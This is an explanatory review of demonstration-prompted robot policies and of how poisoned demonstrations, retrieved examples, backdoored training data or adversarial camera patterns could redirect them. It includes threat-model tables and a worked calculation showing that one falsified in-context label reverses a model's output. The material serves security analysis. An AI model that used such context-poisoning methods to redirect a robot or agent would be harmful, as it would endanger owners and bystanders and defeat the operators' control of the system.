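# In-Context Demonstrations as a Way to Redirect Robot and Agent Policies

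## Policies, demonstrations and what an attacker can alter

In robotics, a policy is the function that maps what a robot observes to its next action. In most current research robots, it is a neural network trained on data. Since 2017, researchers have built policies that also take a recording of a task as input and carry out that task without further training. These robots are quick to teach because one recording may be enough, but a person who can change that recording may also be able to change what the robot does.

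A hypothetical kitchen robot's input includes a recording of its owner putting a cup in a cupboard, so the robot puts the next cup there too. If someone replaces the recording with one of a cup going into the bin, the robot throws the cups away, even though its network is unchanged and its motors and cameras still work.

### Policies and how they learn

At each step, a policy receives an observation (camera images, joint positions, sometimes the force on the fingers) and produces an action, such as a small movement of the hand. The robot moves, the scene changes, and the policy receives a new observation. A trajectory is the time-ordered record of these observations and actions, sometimes with rewards, which are numerical scores for how well the task is going. A demonstration is a trajectory, or just a video, in which someone does the task properly.

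Imitation learning builds a policy from demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, gives a neural network the observations from the demonstrations and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the output is close to the demonstrator's actions. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs many trials and a reward function. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues pointed out in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017) that writing a reward function can be much harder than giving a demonstration.

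Large pretrained models now do much of this work. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions; OpenVLA and π0 are well-known examples. A language-model planner writes a plan and leaves the movements to a separate controller. For the instruction to put the cup away, the plan might be to find the cup, grasp it, open the cupboard and place it inside. *SoK*, a review of robot security (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes a robot as a chain of four stages. Perception produces observations, planning turns the instruction and observations into a plan, the policy turns the plan into actions, and lower-level control turns actions into motor commands. In this scheme, language models usually do the planning, while a VLA covers both planning and policy. Planners and policies can both take examples in their input, so an altered example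 can enter at either stage.

### Training on a demonstration and reading one

Fine-tuning uses a recording of a cup going into a cupboard as training data and changes the network's weights. In-context learning places the recording in the network's input, where the network uses it while acting, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes in-context imitation as performing a new task after observing a few videos or sensorimotor demonstrations, "without permanent weight changes".

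Duan and colleagues write such a policy as π(a | o, d), the probability of action a given the current observation o and a demonstration d, where d is a list of observation–action pairs. Supplying a new demonstration in context changes d and keeps π fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes π itself. A recording used as d is a demonstration prompt, and a policy trained to carry out whatever task d shows is a demonstration-prompted policy.

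One system can learn a task either from a demonstration in its input or through fine-tuning. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks when the model had a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its input. Ten steps of fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task, about 50 demonstrations, raised that to 83%. The fine-tuning changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so a small change to a network can produce a good deal of new behaviour.

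Where a robot stores what it learns from a demonstration matters most for security. In their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish five places: the supplied context, a running internal state, episodes retrieved from storage, "fast" weights that change during use, and updated weights that persist into later tasks. They propose to find out which one produced a behaviour by removing the recording, clearing the state, blocking retrieval and restoring the old weights, one at a time. The same procedure should help to locate a malicious change. If the kitchen robot only reads the bin recording, deleting the file is enough to remove its effect, provided no copy remains in an archive. Deleting it won't undo the change if somebody has fine-tuned the robot on the recording.

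The term "one-shot" refers only to the number of demonstrations. Some one-shot methods use their single demonstration to update weights, so the term alone does not establish whether weights change.

### From block stacking to video prompts

Teaching robots by demonstration is much older than neural policies. Generalist AI traces it to a 1954 patent for the Unimate, an early industrial robot, and to the Copy Demo at MIT in 1970. The modern work begins with Duan and colleagues, who trained a neural policy to stack blocks with a seven-jointed arm. They took two demonstrations of the same task, gave the network all of one and a single observation from the other, and trained it to predict the action that went with that observation. The approach works because training this way across many tasks rewards the network for using the demonstration to work out which task it faces. The policy's observations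 were lists of block positions relative to the gripper, not camera images.

Later work loosened these conditions. *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) used video of a robot arm built differently from the one being controlled, and tested on tasks left out of training. By then GPT-3 had made in-context learning familiar in language models, and roboticists borrowed the idea. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) briefly describes the systems that followed. Vid2Robot takes videos of people, Keypoint Action Tokens turns demonstrations into sequences of visual and action tokens, Instant Policy works from graphs, and the In-Context Robot Transformer (ICRT) predicts the next item in a stream of sensor readings and actions, much as a language model continues a text. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* adds a record of contact forces, so the prompt can also show how hard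 to press.

*What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICRT was trained on only 1,098 trajectories from 29 tasks. The same paper presents Behavior Prompting Policy, a research system that follows a single sensorimotor demonstration. The 2026 industrial models are far larger. GEN-1.5 acquired its in-context ability without training aimed at it, and Skild AI's *Introducing S1* presents a model that carries out unfamiliar tasks of up to ten minutes from one human video. Of the 412 works in the survey by Huang and colleagues, 297 first appeared in 2024 or later.

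### Who could alter what the robot reads

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by these properties and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, a black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. An adaptive attacker knows the defence or observes its behaviour, and adjusts to it.

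The context of a demonstration-prompted robot can come from several sources, and the access an attacker needs differs a great deal between them.

| Source of context | Who could alter it | Access that takes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's recording, from a phone or the robot's own cameras | Anyone who can swap the file, or perform a different task in front of the camera | Write access to the device or folder, or presence in the room | While the recording stays in the input, and again whenever someone reuses the file |
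| Handheld gripper that records the hand's motion | Someone with the gripper, or with control of its app or its link to the robot | The device itself, or a position on the network | The same as for a user's recording |
| Web video | The uploader, the hosting site, or whoever supplies the link | A public account may be enough, with no access to the robot | While users keep choosing that video; until retraining if a developer has trained on it |
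| Episode retrieved from an archive | Anyone who can add or edit records, perhaps including other users | Write access, plus a record similar enough to the task for the system to select it | Until someone deletes the record; it can return with every similar task |
| The system's own history | Someone who changes the scene, the sensor messages or the saved log | Presence near the robot, or access to its messages or storage | Seconds in a short rolling window, much longer if the system saves a summary |

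These entries are inferred from how the systems take in information, so they describe possible routes rather than demonstrated attacks. The gripper of Patel and colleagues is built around an iPhone, and an app streams the demonstration wirelessly to the policy, so the phone, the app and the link all belong in the threat model. GEN-1.5 accepts recordings from handheld grippers, the robot's own earlier runs and simulation, and in some cases it can copy a person it sees through its cameras. An operator chooses recordings in a drag-and-drop interface. If the kitchen robot had such an interface, an attacker could replace the file labelled "cup in cupboard" with one that shows a cup going into the bin, and the owner could select it without knowing, unless something checked that the file was still the original.

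A result from Generalist AI suggests that adding a recording to a model's input could affect its behavior as much as replacing one, so an attacker might not need to replace anything. The company put recordings of two tasks in the input together, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The model performed the tasks in sequence and supplied the movements in between. The company presents this as a convenience, and neither recording was adversarial.

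How long an alteration lasts depends on how operators manage the data as much as on the model. GEN-1.5 has a 30-second window, which the prompt shares with the robot's recent observations. A misleading observation soon drops out of that window, but the prompt stays for as long as the operator keeps it there. An archive has no such limit, so a poisoned record in an agent's memory can remain after the session that created it ends. A user might choose a web video as a prompt, and developers also train on such videos. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* describes Skild AI's use of human videos from the internet as training data.

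### Poisoned context, poisoned training data and altered live inputs

Swapping the cup recording is an example of context poisoning, which means altering the examples, history or retrieved records that a fixed model reads when it acts. The attacker needs access to this material but doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights. The altered file doesn't have to look strange, and can be an ordinary recording of a cup going into a bin.

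Training-data poisoning alters the data used to learn a policy's weights. It often plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a particular word, object or pattern. For example, an attacker might add demonstrations to the kitchen robot's training set in which cups with a red sticker go into the bin. The trained robot would still handle plain cups correctly, so it would pass a test that used only plain cups. In the threat model of *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), the attacker has full access to the dataset but cannot access the internals of the trained policy, and later shows the trigger to the policy's camera.

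An attacker can alter live inputs, meaning what the robot sees or hears while it works. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists instructions, images and the physical surroundings as the main routes of attack. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a printed-style pattern held in front of the camera lets the attacker steer the robot while the policy still produces smooth, executable movements. The attack does not alter the weights or the stored demonstrations, and removing the pattern removes the source of the interference.

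Not all published taxonomies make these distinctions. Gong and colleagues count altered few-shot examples, the worked examples in a language model's input, as data poisoning, because their category covers any data used to "train, adapt, or condition" a model. This grouping is defensible, since someone has tampered with examples in each case. But in their own coding of the literature, they record the attack on in-context examples as a black-box attack at deployment, and every other attack in the group as a white-box attack during development. The shared label therefore obscures differences in who could mount the attacks and in the repair needed.

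The boundary between context and live input is less firm. When a person performs a task in front of the robot's cameras, the observation is at first part of the live scene, but it becomes a demonstration if the system keeps it and consults it in later decisions.

### Failure and redirection

An untargeted attack only makes the task fail, while a targeted attack, or redirection, makes the system do something the attacker chose. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) defines this distinction mathematically for surgical robots. Its "disruptive" attack searches for the altered input that pushes the policy's action as far as possible, in any direction, from what it would otherwise have been. Its "steering" attack pushes the action in a direction the attacker specifies.

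Making a robot complete a different task is much harder than steering one action. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up and places a cup when the instruction named a bowl. The arm has to approach, grasp, carry and set down the cup, and the attacker's influence has to persist through every new observation. This difficulty probably explains why targeted control over long action sequences was still "largely unexplored" in late 2025, according to *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on VLAs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that most of the existing attacks in that benchmark caused untargeted failures or froze the robot.

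A demonstration-prompted policy may remove much of the difficulty for an attacker, because its training has already taught it to turn a recording into a complete, self-correcting sequence of movements. An attacker who supplies the recording can use that skill. Even without an attacker, a policy can perform the wrong task well. Patel and colleagues trained a policy on just three ways of folding a sweater and prompted it 25 times to fold from the bottom up. It did so 15 times, folded the right sleeve instead six times, and started correctly but switched to the left sleeve four times. They attribute the errors to misidentifying the task, since the policy performed the wrong fold competently.

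Competence of this kind makes the problem harder to notice. If the kitchen robot drops the cup or stalls halfway, a monitor can react to the impact or the delay, but neither occurs when the robot moves the cup smoothly into the bin. Comparing the run with the recording would not help either, because the two match. Detecting the problem requires independent information about what the owner wanted.

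The clean success rate is the share of unattacked trials in which the robot completes the intended task. The attack success rate is the share of attacked trials in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Suppose the robot is meant to put a cup in the cupboard, and in 100 attacked trials the cup ends up in the bin 70 times, on the floor 20 times and in the cupboard 10 times. The attack success rate is 90% if the attacker only wanted the task to fail, but 70% if the attacker wanted the cup in the bin. If a paper reports only that task success fell to 10%, readers can't tell how often the attack redirected the robot to the bin and how often it only made the task fail.

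Many of the published rates come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks whose four suites cover spatial relations, different objects, different goals and long tasks. Without an attack, the VLA π0.5 completes 96.9% of the tasks on average. Patel and colleagues call the benchmark saturated and note that it tests policies only on tasks they were trained on.

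## How a demonstration steers a robot policy

A demonstration can redirect a robot only if the policy uses it. LIBERO is a poor test of this because a short instruction is enough to identify each task. Patel and colleagues found that a policy given demonstrations completed 97.5% of the original LIBERO tasks, while a similar policy given written instructions completed 96.2%. They therefore built new benchmarks with tasks that the policy has not trained on and that the scene does not reveal. The results on these benchmarks show in some detail how the policy converts a demonstration into movement.

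### Inside Behavior Prompting Policy

Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) first cuts the demonstration prompt into chunks, typically one second long. Each chunk contains only one camera observation and one reading of the robot's body position, but every action up to the next chunk. A small network merges each chunk into a single vector (a list of numbers), so a 12-second recording becomes about a dozen vectors.

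While the robot works, another network compares the current observation with these vectors using attention, an operation also used in language models. The network scores each chunk, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends the chunks in those proportions. If the kitchen robot has just closed its hand around the cup, the chunk in which the demonstrator is holding the cup can receive most of the weight, and the blend then contains the movement towards the cupboard that followed.

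The action decoder uses diffusion to turn this blend and the current observation into a short series of actions. It starts from random numbers and removes noise in 16 steps. The robot carries out some of these actions, takes a new observation and repeats the comparison. BPP processes the recording only once, at the start of a run, and reuses the stored vectors, so an attacker who edits the file after that point should have no effect until the next run.

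Patel and colleagues trained BPP on pairs of demonstrations of the same task, as Duan and colleagues had done with blocks. The objects were in different positions each time, so repeating the recorded movements would not have worked. Nobody labelled which moments in the two recordings corresponded, so the network had to learn that from the data.

In *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead treat the demonstration and the robot's own run as one long sequence. Their model, ICRT, is a single network that predicts how the sequence continues. During training, they join several recordings of the same task end to end, mark the first few as the prompt, and count prediction errors only on the actions after the prompt. When the robot runs, each new observation and action is added to the sequence after the demonstration.

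ICRT keeps the whole history of a run in its context, while BPP keeps the prompt and a short window of recent observations. ICRT is faster, at 6.5 milliseconds per decision against 49 for BPP, but its runs can't last longer than the context length used in training. If an attacker inserts a false observation, it stays in ICRT's context until the run ends, whereas BPP soon drops it.

### Drawing from one demonstration

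In Patel and colleagues' main benchmark, DrawAnything, a policy trains on up to 2,000 computer-generated drawings made of lines, curves and ovals, with five demonstrations of each. The test uses 50 new drawings made by a person. For each one, the policy receives one demonstration and has to reproduce the drawing on a board at a different angle. The error is the typical distance, in pixels, between the lines the policy drew and the lines it should have drawn.

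In simulation, BPP's error was 3.43 pixels, 80.7% lower than that of a policy with the same action decoder that received only a picture of the finished drawing (goal-image conditioning). On a physical robot arm drawing with a marker, the reduction was 47.9%. ICRT's error in simulation was 5.07 pixels. Most of its gap to BPP came from its simpler action decoder, not from how it processes the prompt. When Patel and colleagues replaced BPP's diffusion decoder with a simpler one like ICRT's, BPP's error rose to 4.84 pixels.

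They also removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. Without the recorded actions, BPP reproduced new drawings less accurately. With less than one image per second, it could barely follow them at all. It needed the images to find its place in the recording, and the actions helped it get the details right. A demonstration prompt thus controls the goal of a task and how the robot performs it, so an attacker who supplies the prompt might control both.

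In another experiment, Patel and colleagues restored the canvas at step 60 to its state at step 30, erasing three seconds of drawing, and left the prompt unchanged. BPP's error rose by 5.48 pixels and ICRT's by 10.47. ICRT's history still contained the erased strokes, which probably explains much of the difference. The experiment did not involve an attack, but the result suggests that a false history would do more harm to a policy that retains all of it.

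### The prompt as a series of sub-goals

Patel and colleagues then plotted which chunks received the most attention during a run. On drawing tasks, attention moved steadily through the recording, staying close to the part that matched the current canvas. When they erased part of the drawing, attention jumped back from chunk 11 to chunk 7, which matched the partly erased canvas, and then moved forward again.

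They found a similar pattern on LIBERO-Gen, their extension of LIBERO to hundreds of tasks in shared scenes, but there the attention jumped from one milestone to the next, such as the next object to grasp or the place to put it. They conclude that BPP uses the prompt as a series of sub-goals. At each moment, it finds the part of the recording that resembles the current situation and uses it to determine what should happen next.

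Attention plots alone are weak evidence, because a network can put weight on something that hardly affects its output. The jump after the erasure and the damage from thinning out the images make the explanation more convincing. But the analysis covers only BPP, and other policies may use their prompts differently.

If the explanation is right, an attacker would need to change only part of the recording. The kitchen robot's prompt could show the correct approach, grasp and lift, with only the last two seconds changed so that the cup goes into the bin. The robot would behave properly until it reached that part, and a person who watched the start of the run would see nothing wrong. Patel and colleagues did not test such an edit.

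The tests did cover accidental damage to the prompt. Slowing the prompt to 1.25 times its length raised the drawing error by 5.9%, shaky movements raised it by 7.4%, and three inserted pauses raised it by 24%. This tolerance for imperfect recordings helps ordinary users, but it would also help an attacker.

### Why the variety of training tasks matters

A policy doesn't automatically follow its prompt, as Patel and colleagues' sweater experiment showed. BPP had about 150 full demonstrations of each of the three folds, but it succeeded in only 59 of 75 trials across the three folds. A version that received written instructions succeeded in 74. BPP dropped the sleeve in four of its 16 failures and did part or all of the wrong fold in the other 12.

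With only three tasks, the prompt has to select one of three options, and a few words are enough for that. A recording also contains a lot of irrelevant detail, such as its length and how the sweater was lying. Patel and colleagues suggest that BPP may have learned to rely on accidental cues, such as a background that appeared more often with one fold. If so, someone might change the fold by changing the background of the recording, which would be harder to notice than a demonstration of the wrong task.

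Variety in training helps because it prevents the policy from inferring the task without the demonstration. Duan and colleagues write the policy as π(a | o, d), where o is the current observation and d is the demonstration. If the table holds one cup and the robot only ever puts cups away, o already determines the task. The network can then predict every action correctly without using d, so training doesn't teach it to use d.

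Fu and colleagues had this problem with DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations in which many scenes allow only one task. They therefore made more recordings in scenes that each allowed more than two tasks, so that a network that ignored the prompt would often choose the wrong one. Even then, a network can memorise a handful of tasks and use the prompt only to choose between them, and the sweater policy may have done something like this. Memorising 2,000 drawings is much harder and doesn't help with a new drawing, whereas looking up the next stroke in the prompt works for every drawing.

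The drawing results fit this explanation. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the policy was better when they covered many drawings with a few recordings of each, rather than a few drawings with many recordings. The error on new drawings kept falling until the training set contained about 1,000 drawings. On LIBERO-Gen, where new tasks recombine familiar steps, a few hundred training tasks were enough for prompting to help. BPP's success rate on new combinations of objects and places was 13.2% higher than with language. The gain was 10.7% on new two-step tasks, and 20.8% when training had left out the situations in which the second step begins.

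In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues found a related effect in a much larger model from the company Physical Intelligence, steered mainly with language and images. Removing the most varied fifth of the model's robot data hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

BPP learns from pairs of recordings that developers have put in the same group. If one group contains two ways of grasping a cup, training will often pair a prompt that shows one grasp with a run that uses the other, so the policy learns to ignore the grasp in the prompt. If the developers put the two grasps in separate groups, the policy learns to copy the one it is shown. The grouping therefore limits what an attacker can control through the prompt, though I doubt many developers consider this when they group recordings.

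But varied training does not guarantee success. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, trained ICRT on most of the tasks in two LIBERO suites and tested it on the rest, in scenes where several tasks were possible. Its success rate averaged 16.27%, and was below 1% in the kitchen and study scenes. They then added to every step of the demonstration a sketch of the gripper's future path, drawn as five points on the camera image. Their best model averaged 54.05%. A comparable model that learned to predict such paths but did not receive them in its prompt reached 30.36%, so much of the gain came from including the paths in the prompt.

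### Examples retrieved from an archive

BPP follows one recording that somebody has chosen. *RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the robot search an archive while it works. At each decision, the system converts the image from the top camera into a vector, finds the four stored moments with the most similar images, and places them in the model's context, along with the action the demonstrator took at each one.

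Retraining π0-FAST-DROID, an existing VLA, on 400 demonstrations taught it to use such examples. A user could then teach it a new task by adding 20 demonstrations to the archive, with no further training. Over eight new tasks with ten trials each, the retrained model fully completed the task in 31.25% of trials, compared with 2.5% for the original model.

RICL also copies part of the stored action directly into its output. It represents movements as a series of tokens, and for each token it computes

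output = e^(−λd) × stored action + (1 − e^(−λd)) × network's prediction.

In this formula, d is the distance from the current image to the most similar stored image (not to the demonstration, as above), and λ is a constant. If the images match exactly, d is zero and the robot repeats the stored action whatever the network predicts. At λd = 1 the stored action has a weight of about 37%, and at λd = 3 about 5%. The most dangerous record in the archive would therefore be one whose image closely matches the current one but whose action is different.

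Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, come closest to testing this kind of policy with the wrong examples. They trained a RICL model on LIBERO and ran it on 25 tasks with ten starting scenes each. It succeeded in 40.0% of trials when it retrieved examples by image similarity and in 26.0% when it drew them at random, even though only about 4% of the random examples came from the right task.

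I would not take this as strong evidence of security. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may gain something from examples of other tasks, or may partly ignore irrelevant ones. Their comparison cannot separate these explanations because all four retrieval methods supplied examples. The gap between random and image-based retrieval is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.4 to 28.8 percentage points once they allow for differences between tasks. An attacker would choose examples that resemble the current scene, whereas random examples tend to look unlike it and so get little weight in the formula above.

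Some wrong examples look like the right ones. Liu and colleagues found that image matching repeatedly confused two tasks that use the same bowl and cabinet, one ending with the bowl in the bottom drawer and the other with the bowl on top. They counted how often the robot completed the intended task, but not how often it completed the task in the wrong examples. The drop from 40% to 26% therefore shows that the robot failed more often, but it is unknown how often the wrong examples redirected it to the other task.

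### Videos of people, and recordings from elsewhere

A video of a person contains no robot actions, so the policy has to infer the corresponding movements. Skild AI trained S1 on pairs of demonstrations and robot runs in which only the demonstration identified the task. The person in the video may be in a different room from the robot and filmed from a different angle. *HOST* (2026) describes a system that links the robot's movements more closely to the video. It matches the robot's progress to the video's and predicts the robot's movements from what comes next in the video.

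Skild compared S1 with a version that receives written instructions. Both versions used the same data, computing power and design apart from the prompt. After training on 100,000 hours of data, S1 had an average success rate per step of 66% on unseen tasks, and the language version had 9%. Skild confirms both figures in its own post. The tests were in-house, and a person stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps, so the 66% is not the share of tasks that S1 completed.

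The difference is large for long tasks. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish without help in fewer than 2% of runs. Real steps aren't independent, and S1 often retries after a mistake, so the true figure could be much higher. The comparison with language is still informative because Skild measured both versions the same way. The comparison also fits the sweater study, where, with only 1,000 hours of data, the language version led on familiar tasks by 53% to 43%.

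S1 adapts demonstrations rather than copying them exactly. In one video, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but S1 performed the same step with a controlled movement. In another, the demonstrator watered a plant with a watering can, and S1 used a cup of water because that was all it had. Skild also reports that S1 performs well in scenes that differ from the video until the robot has to switch arms.

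I see little reason to expect a model of this kind to correct a malicious demonstration. S1 corrected how the demonstrator pursued a goal, but Skild describes no case in which the goal itself was wrong. A model that is good at inferring goals would infer from the altered kitchen recording that cups belong in the bin, and might then put them there more reliably than the demonstrator did.

Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 can follow simulated recordings on a real robot even though its pretraining contained no simulated data. An attacker might therefore be able to make a working prompt without access to a robot, a handheld gripper or the victim's kitchen.

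The company is not sure why GEN-1.5 can follow demonstrations without having been trained to. Developers of other models with long histories therefore can't assume that a model ignores examples in its context just because nobody taught it to follow them.

### Temporary weights and pictures of the next step

The line between reading a demonstration and training on one is less clear in RoboTTT, which Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) built on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model. Most of its weights stay frozen while the robot works, but a small network inside it has "fast" weights that change at every step. These weights, W, follow the rule

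W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇L(f(K_t), V_t).

K_t and V_t are two encodings of the current input, f is the small network, L measures how badly f predicts V_t from K_t, and η sets the size of the correction. Each step of a video changes W slightly. By the end, W holds a compressed record of the video, and the robot uses that record when it acts.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with a toy electronics kit. They trained RoboTTT on 20 circuit layouts, then showed it a video of a person building a new one. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video identified the layout. RoboTTT built the right circuit in six of ten trials. A comparison model with a different kind of memory failed all ten because it picked up the wrong parts or assembled them in the wrong order.

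In a system like this, deleting a malicious video halfway through a run would not undo its effect, because the video has already changed the fast weights. RoboTTT starts each run from the same learned values of W, so a restart should clear the effect. If a developer carried the fast weights over from one run to the next, the effect could last much longer.

Jiang and colleagues also put the robot's own mistakes in the context and trained the model to produce a person's corrections instead of imitating the mistakes. Performance on a toy-car assembly task improved by 36%. Whether a policy copies an example or avoids it therefore depends on how its developers train it.

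π0.7 accepts yet another kind of example, a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate world model (a network that generates images of possible futures) produces these sub-goal images from the current scene and an instruction, at least once every four seconds. The policy then works out which movements lead from the present view to the picture. An attacker could try to influence the instruction, the world model or the images on their way to the policy.

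Ai and colleagues ran a test similar to the kitchen example. Their training data showed robots clearing tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. They instructed π0.7 to do the opposite and throw the dishes away. Earlier models struggled because they tended to repeat the behavior in their training data, but π0.7 followed the instruction much better. In a second test, they told π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge, which also reversed its training data, and the sub-goal images were critical to its success. A robot's habit of putting dishes in the right place gives some accidental protection against bad instructions, which better steering removes.

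*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) shows that an attacker can make a world model predict videos in which a robot arm pursues the attacker's goal, such as putting a cereal box on a stove. When the target was a cheese grater, it usually turned into something harmless in the video, such as a steak, before the arm reached for it. People judged the attack by watching the videos, so the result doesn't establish how often a physical robot would follow them.

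### Are better prompt followers easier to redirect?

Two searches of preprints in late 2026 found no experiment that directly tested an attack on the demonstration prompt of a robot policy with fixed weights. The searches did not cover news, the wider web or work on poisoned retrieval, so such an experiment may exist.

The evidence so far is indirect. The RICL study used random examples, Patel and colleagues damaged prompts without trying to redirect the policy, and the π0.7 test reversed an instruction. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* did redirect robots, but with patterns held up to the live camera. When human operators chose the patterns, the robots reached the attacker's targets in 100% of trials, compared with almost none without the patterns. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies a poisoned context, but its attacker corrupts the rewards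 that the model collects as it acts.

I think the inference holds for a complete swap even without an experiment. BPP has no input that identifies who supplied the recording. If an attacker replaces the owner's file with an ordinary demonstration of another task, the network receives the same input as if the owner had chosen that task. The attack should then succeed as often as the policy does when the owner chooses that task in the same scene. Making the policy better at following prompts for that task would raise the attacker's success rate by the same amount.

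This argument holds only if the scene allows the attacker's task and no other input indicates a different one. BPP and ICRT meet the second condition because only the prompt identifies the task. RICL also receives a written instruction. If that instruction specifies the cupboard but the retrieved examples show the bin, the outcome depends on which input the model learned to rely on, and the published results don't show which.

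Partial changes are harder to predict. A policy could follow honest prompts very well and still ignore small alterations, just as BPP tolerates shaky recordings. It could also respond strongly to a change that a person would never notice, as image classifiers often do. Success rates on honest prompts can't distinguish these cases.

Following prompts badly does not make a policy safe either. The sweater policy made its mistakes with no attacker present, and it may have been responding to the background. Making a policy less responsive to demonstrations would make it much less useful, and its behaviour might then depend on cues that neither the owner nor the developer had thought to check.

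## Why corrupted examples and rewards change decisions

Nobody can trace by hand how an altered frame would change the output of a large robot policy, but a much smaller model that also learns from its context allows exactly that. It receives n examples, each a pair of numbers (x_i, y_i), and then a new number, x_query. It predicts the y that goes with the new number:

prediction = (0.4/n) × sum(x_i y_i) × x_query.

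This is a one-layer linear-attention model, a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Suppose the examples are (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2), so that y always equals x. The products x_i y_i add up to 10, and for a query of 1 the model predicts 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1, which is correct. If an attacker changes the label (the y) of the second example from 2 to −8, its product drops from 4 to −16, so the sum drops to −10 and the model predicts −1. This reverses the answer without changing the query, the other three examples or the model's only weight, 0.4.

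The formula is one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Starting from a line of slope zero, one step of size 0.4 towards fitting the examples gives a slope of (0.4/n) × sum(x_i y_i). So the model does a small amount of training every time it reads its context, although its weight stays fixed. A false example in the context then does the same kind of damage as one in a training set.

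### Dilution and bounded inputs

If each of the four honest examples appears ten times, n is 40, the products add up to 100, and the prediction is still 1. To change it to −1 by altering one label, the attacker must now set that label to −98 instead of −8. Changing a label by an amount δ moves the prediction by (0.4/n) × x_i × δ × x_query, so each example matters less as n grows (dilution).

Adding more examples to dilute a corrupted one gives little protection by itself, because an attacker who can write a label of −8 can usually write −98. It becomes useful when something limits the labels. If the system rejects any label outside the honest range of −2 to 2, the worst single change, from 2 to −2, lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.2 with four examples but only to 0.92 with forty.

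An attacker who can alter many labels can defeat both protections. With forty examples, reversing 13 of the labels at x = 2 and x = −2 pushes the prediction below zero, and with four hundred it takes 126 reversals. Both are just under a third of the context, so adding examples protects against a fixed number of false labels but not a fixed proportion.

A robot's joints can turn only so far, and a pixel can't be darker than black. These limits rule out impossible values, but a recording of a cup going into a bin stays within them.

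The label −8 would be easy to spot, because dividing y by x gives −4 for the altered example and 1 for the other three. The median of these four ratios is still 1, and defences that vote across examples rely on the same idea. The small model doesn't benefit from this because it adds up all the products, even when one is an outlier.

### Hijacking in-context linear regression

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. In their experiments, each x is a list of 20 numbers, its label y is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the context holds 40 examples. The weights differ from task to task, so the model has to infer them from the examples. They showed that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer output any prediction by replacing a single example.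 The attacker can keep an ordinary x and choose the label, or keep any nonzero label and choose x.

The proof gives the false label explicitly. If W stands for the trained weights, the label has to be

y_adv = n × (target − contribution of the other examples) / (x_adv · W x_query).

The factor n again reflects dilution. The denominator measures how closely the altered example aligns with the query. With 20 numbers per example, a randomly chosen x may barely align with the query, and the false label then has to be enormous. An attacker who chooses x can align it with the query and get much more effect from a false label of the same size.

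To use the formula, the attacker has to know the weights, the other examples and the query. For a robot, the query is the current observation, so an example computed for one moment could have a different effect at the next.

Anwar and colleagues then attacked larger transformers with the GPT-2 design, which have no such formula. They started from a blank example and used the model's gradients to adjust it step by step, moving the prediction toward the target. Changing the x of one example was enough to bring the prediction close to the target. Changing labels generally required several examples, so these models resist false labels better than the linear one.

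The exact attack formula for the linear model made the GPT-2 models' predictions much less accurate, but did not move them to the attacker's target. In the terms used for robots, the attack redirected the model it was built for but only disrupted another. Attacks transferred well between small GPT-2 models but poorly between larger ones, even when two models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. An attacker who wants to redirect a model may therefore need access to that model or a very close copy.

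As the arithmetic predicts, longer contexts helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples but made almost no difference when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion of them.

### When dilution fails

Linear attention treats the context as one large sum, but ordinary attention, which Behavior Prompting Policy uses to search its prompt, can give a single example nearly all the weight. Suppose an altered example scores 5 for the current query and all the others score 0. Its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 98% with four examples and still 79% with forty. If all the scores were equal, its weight would drop from 25% with four examples to 2.5% with forty. An altered segment of a demonstration prompt may therefore be diluted very little if it closely matches the current scene.

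More context can even make the model less accurate. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proves, for a simple attention model, that a distracting item is more likely to capture too much attention as the number of items, N, rises, because there are more chances for one to score highly by accident. To stay accurate, the model needs the right item to outscore the others by a margin that grows like √(log N). Going from 10 items to 1,000 would require a margin about 1.7 times as large, so the effect grows slowly, but it works against dilution.

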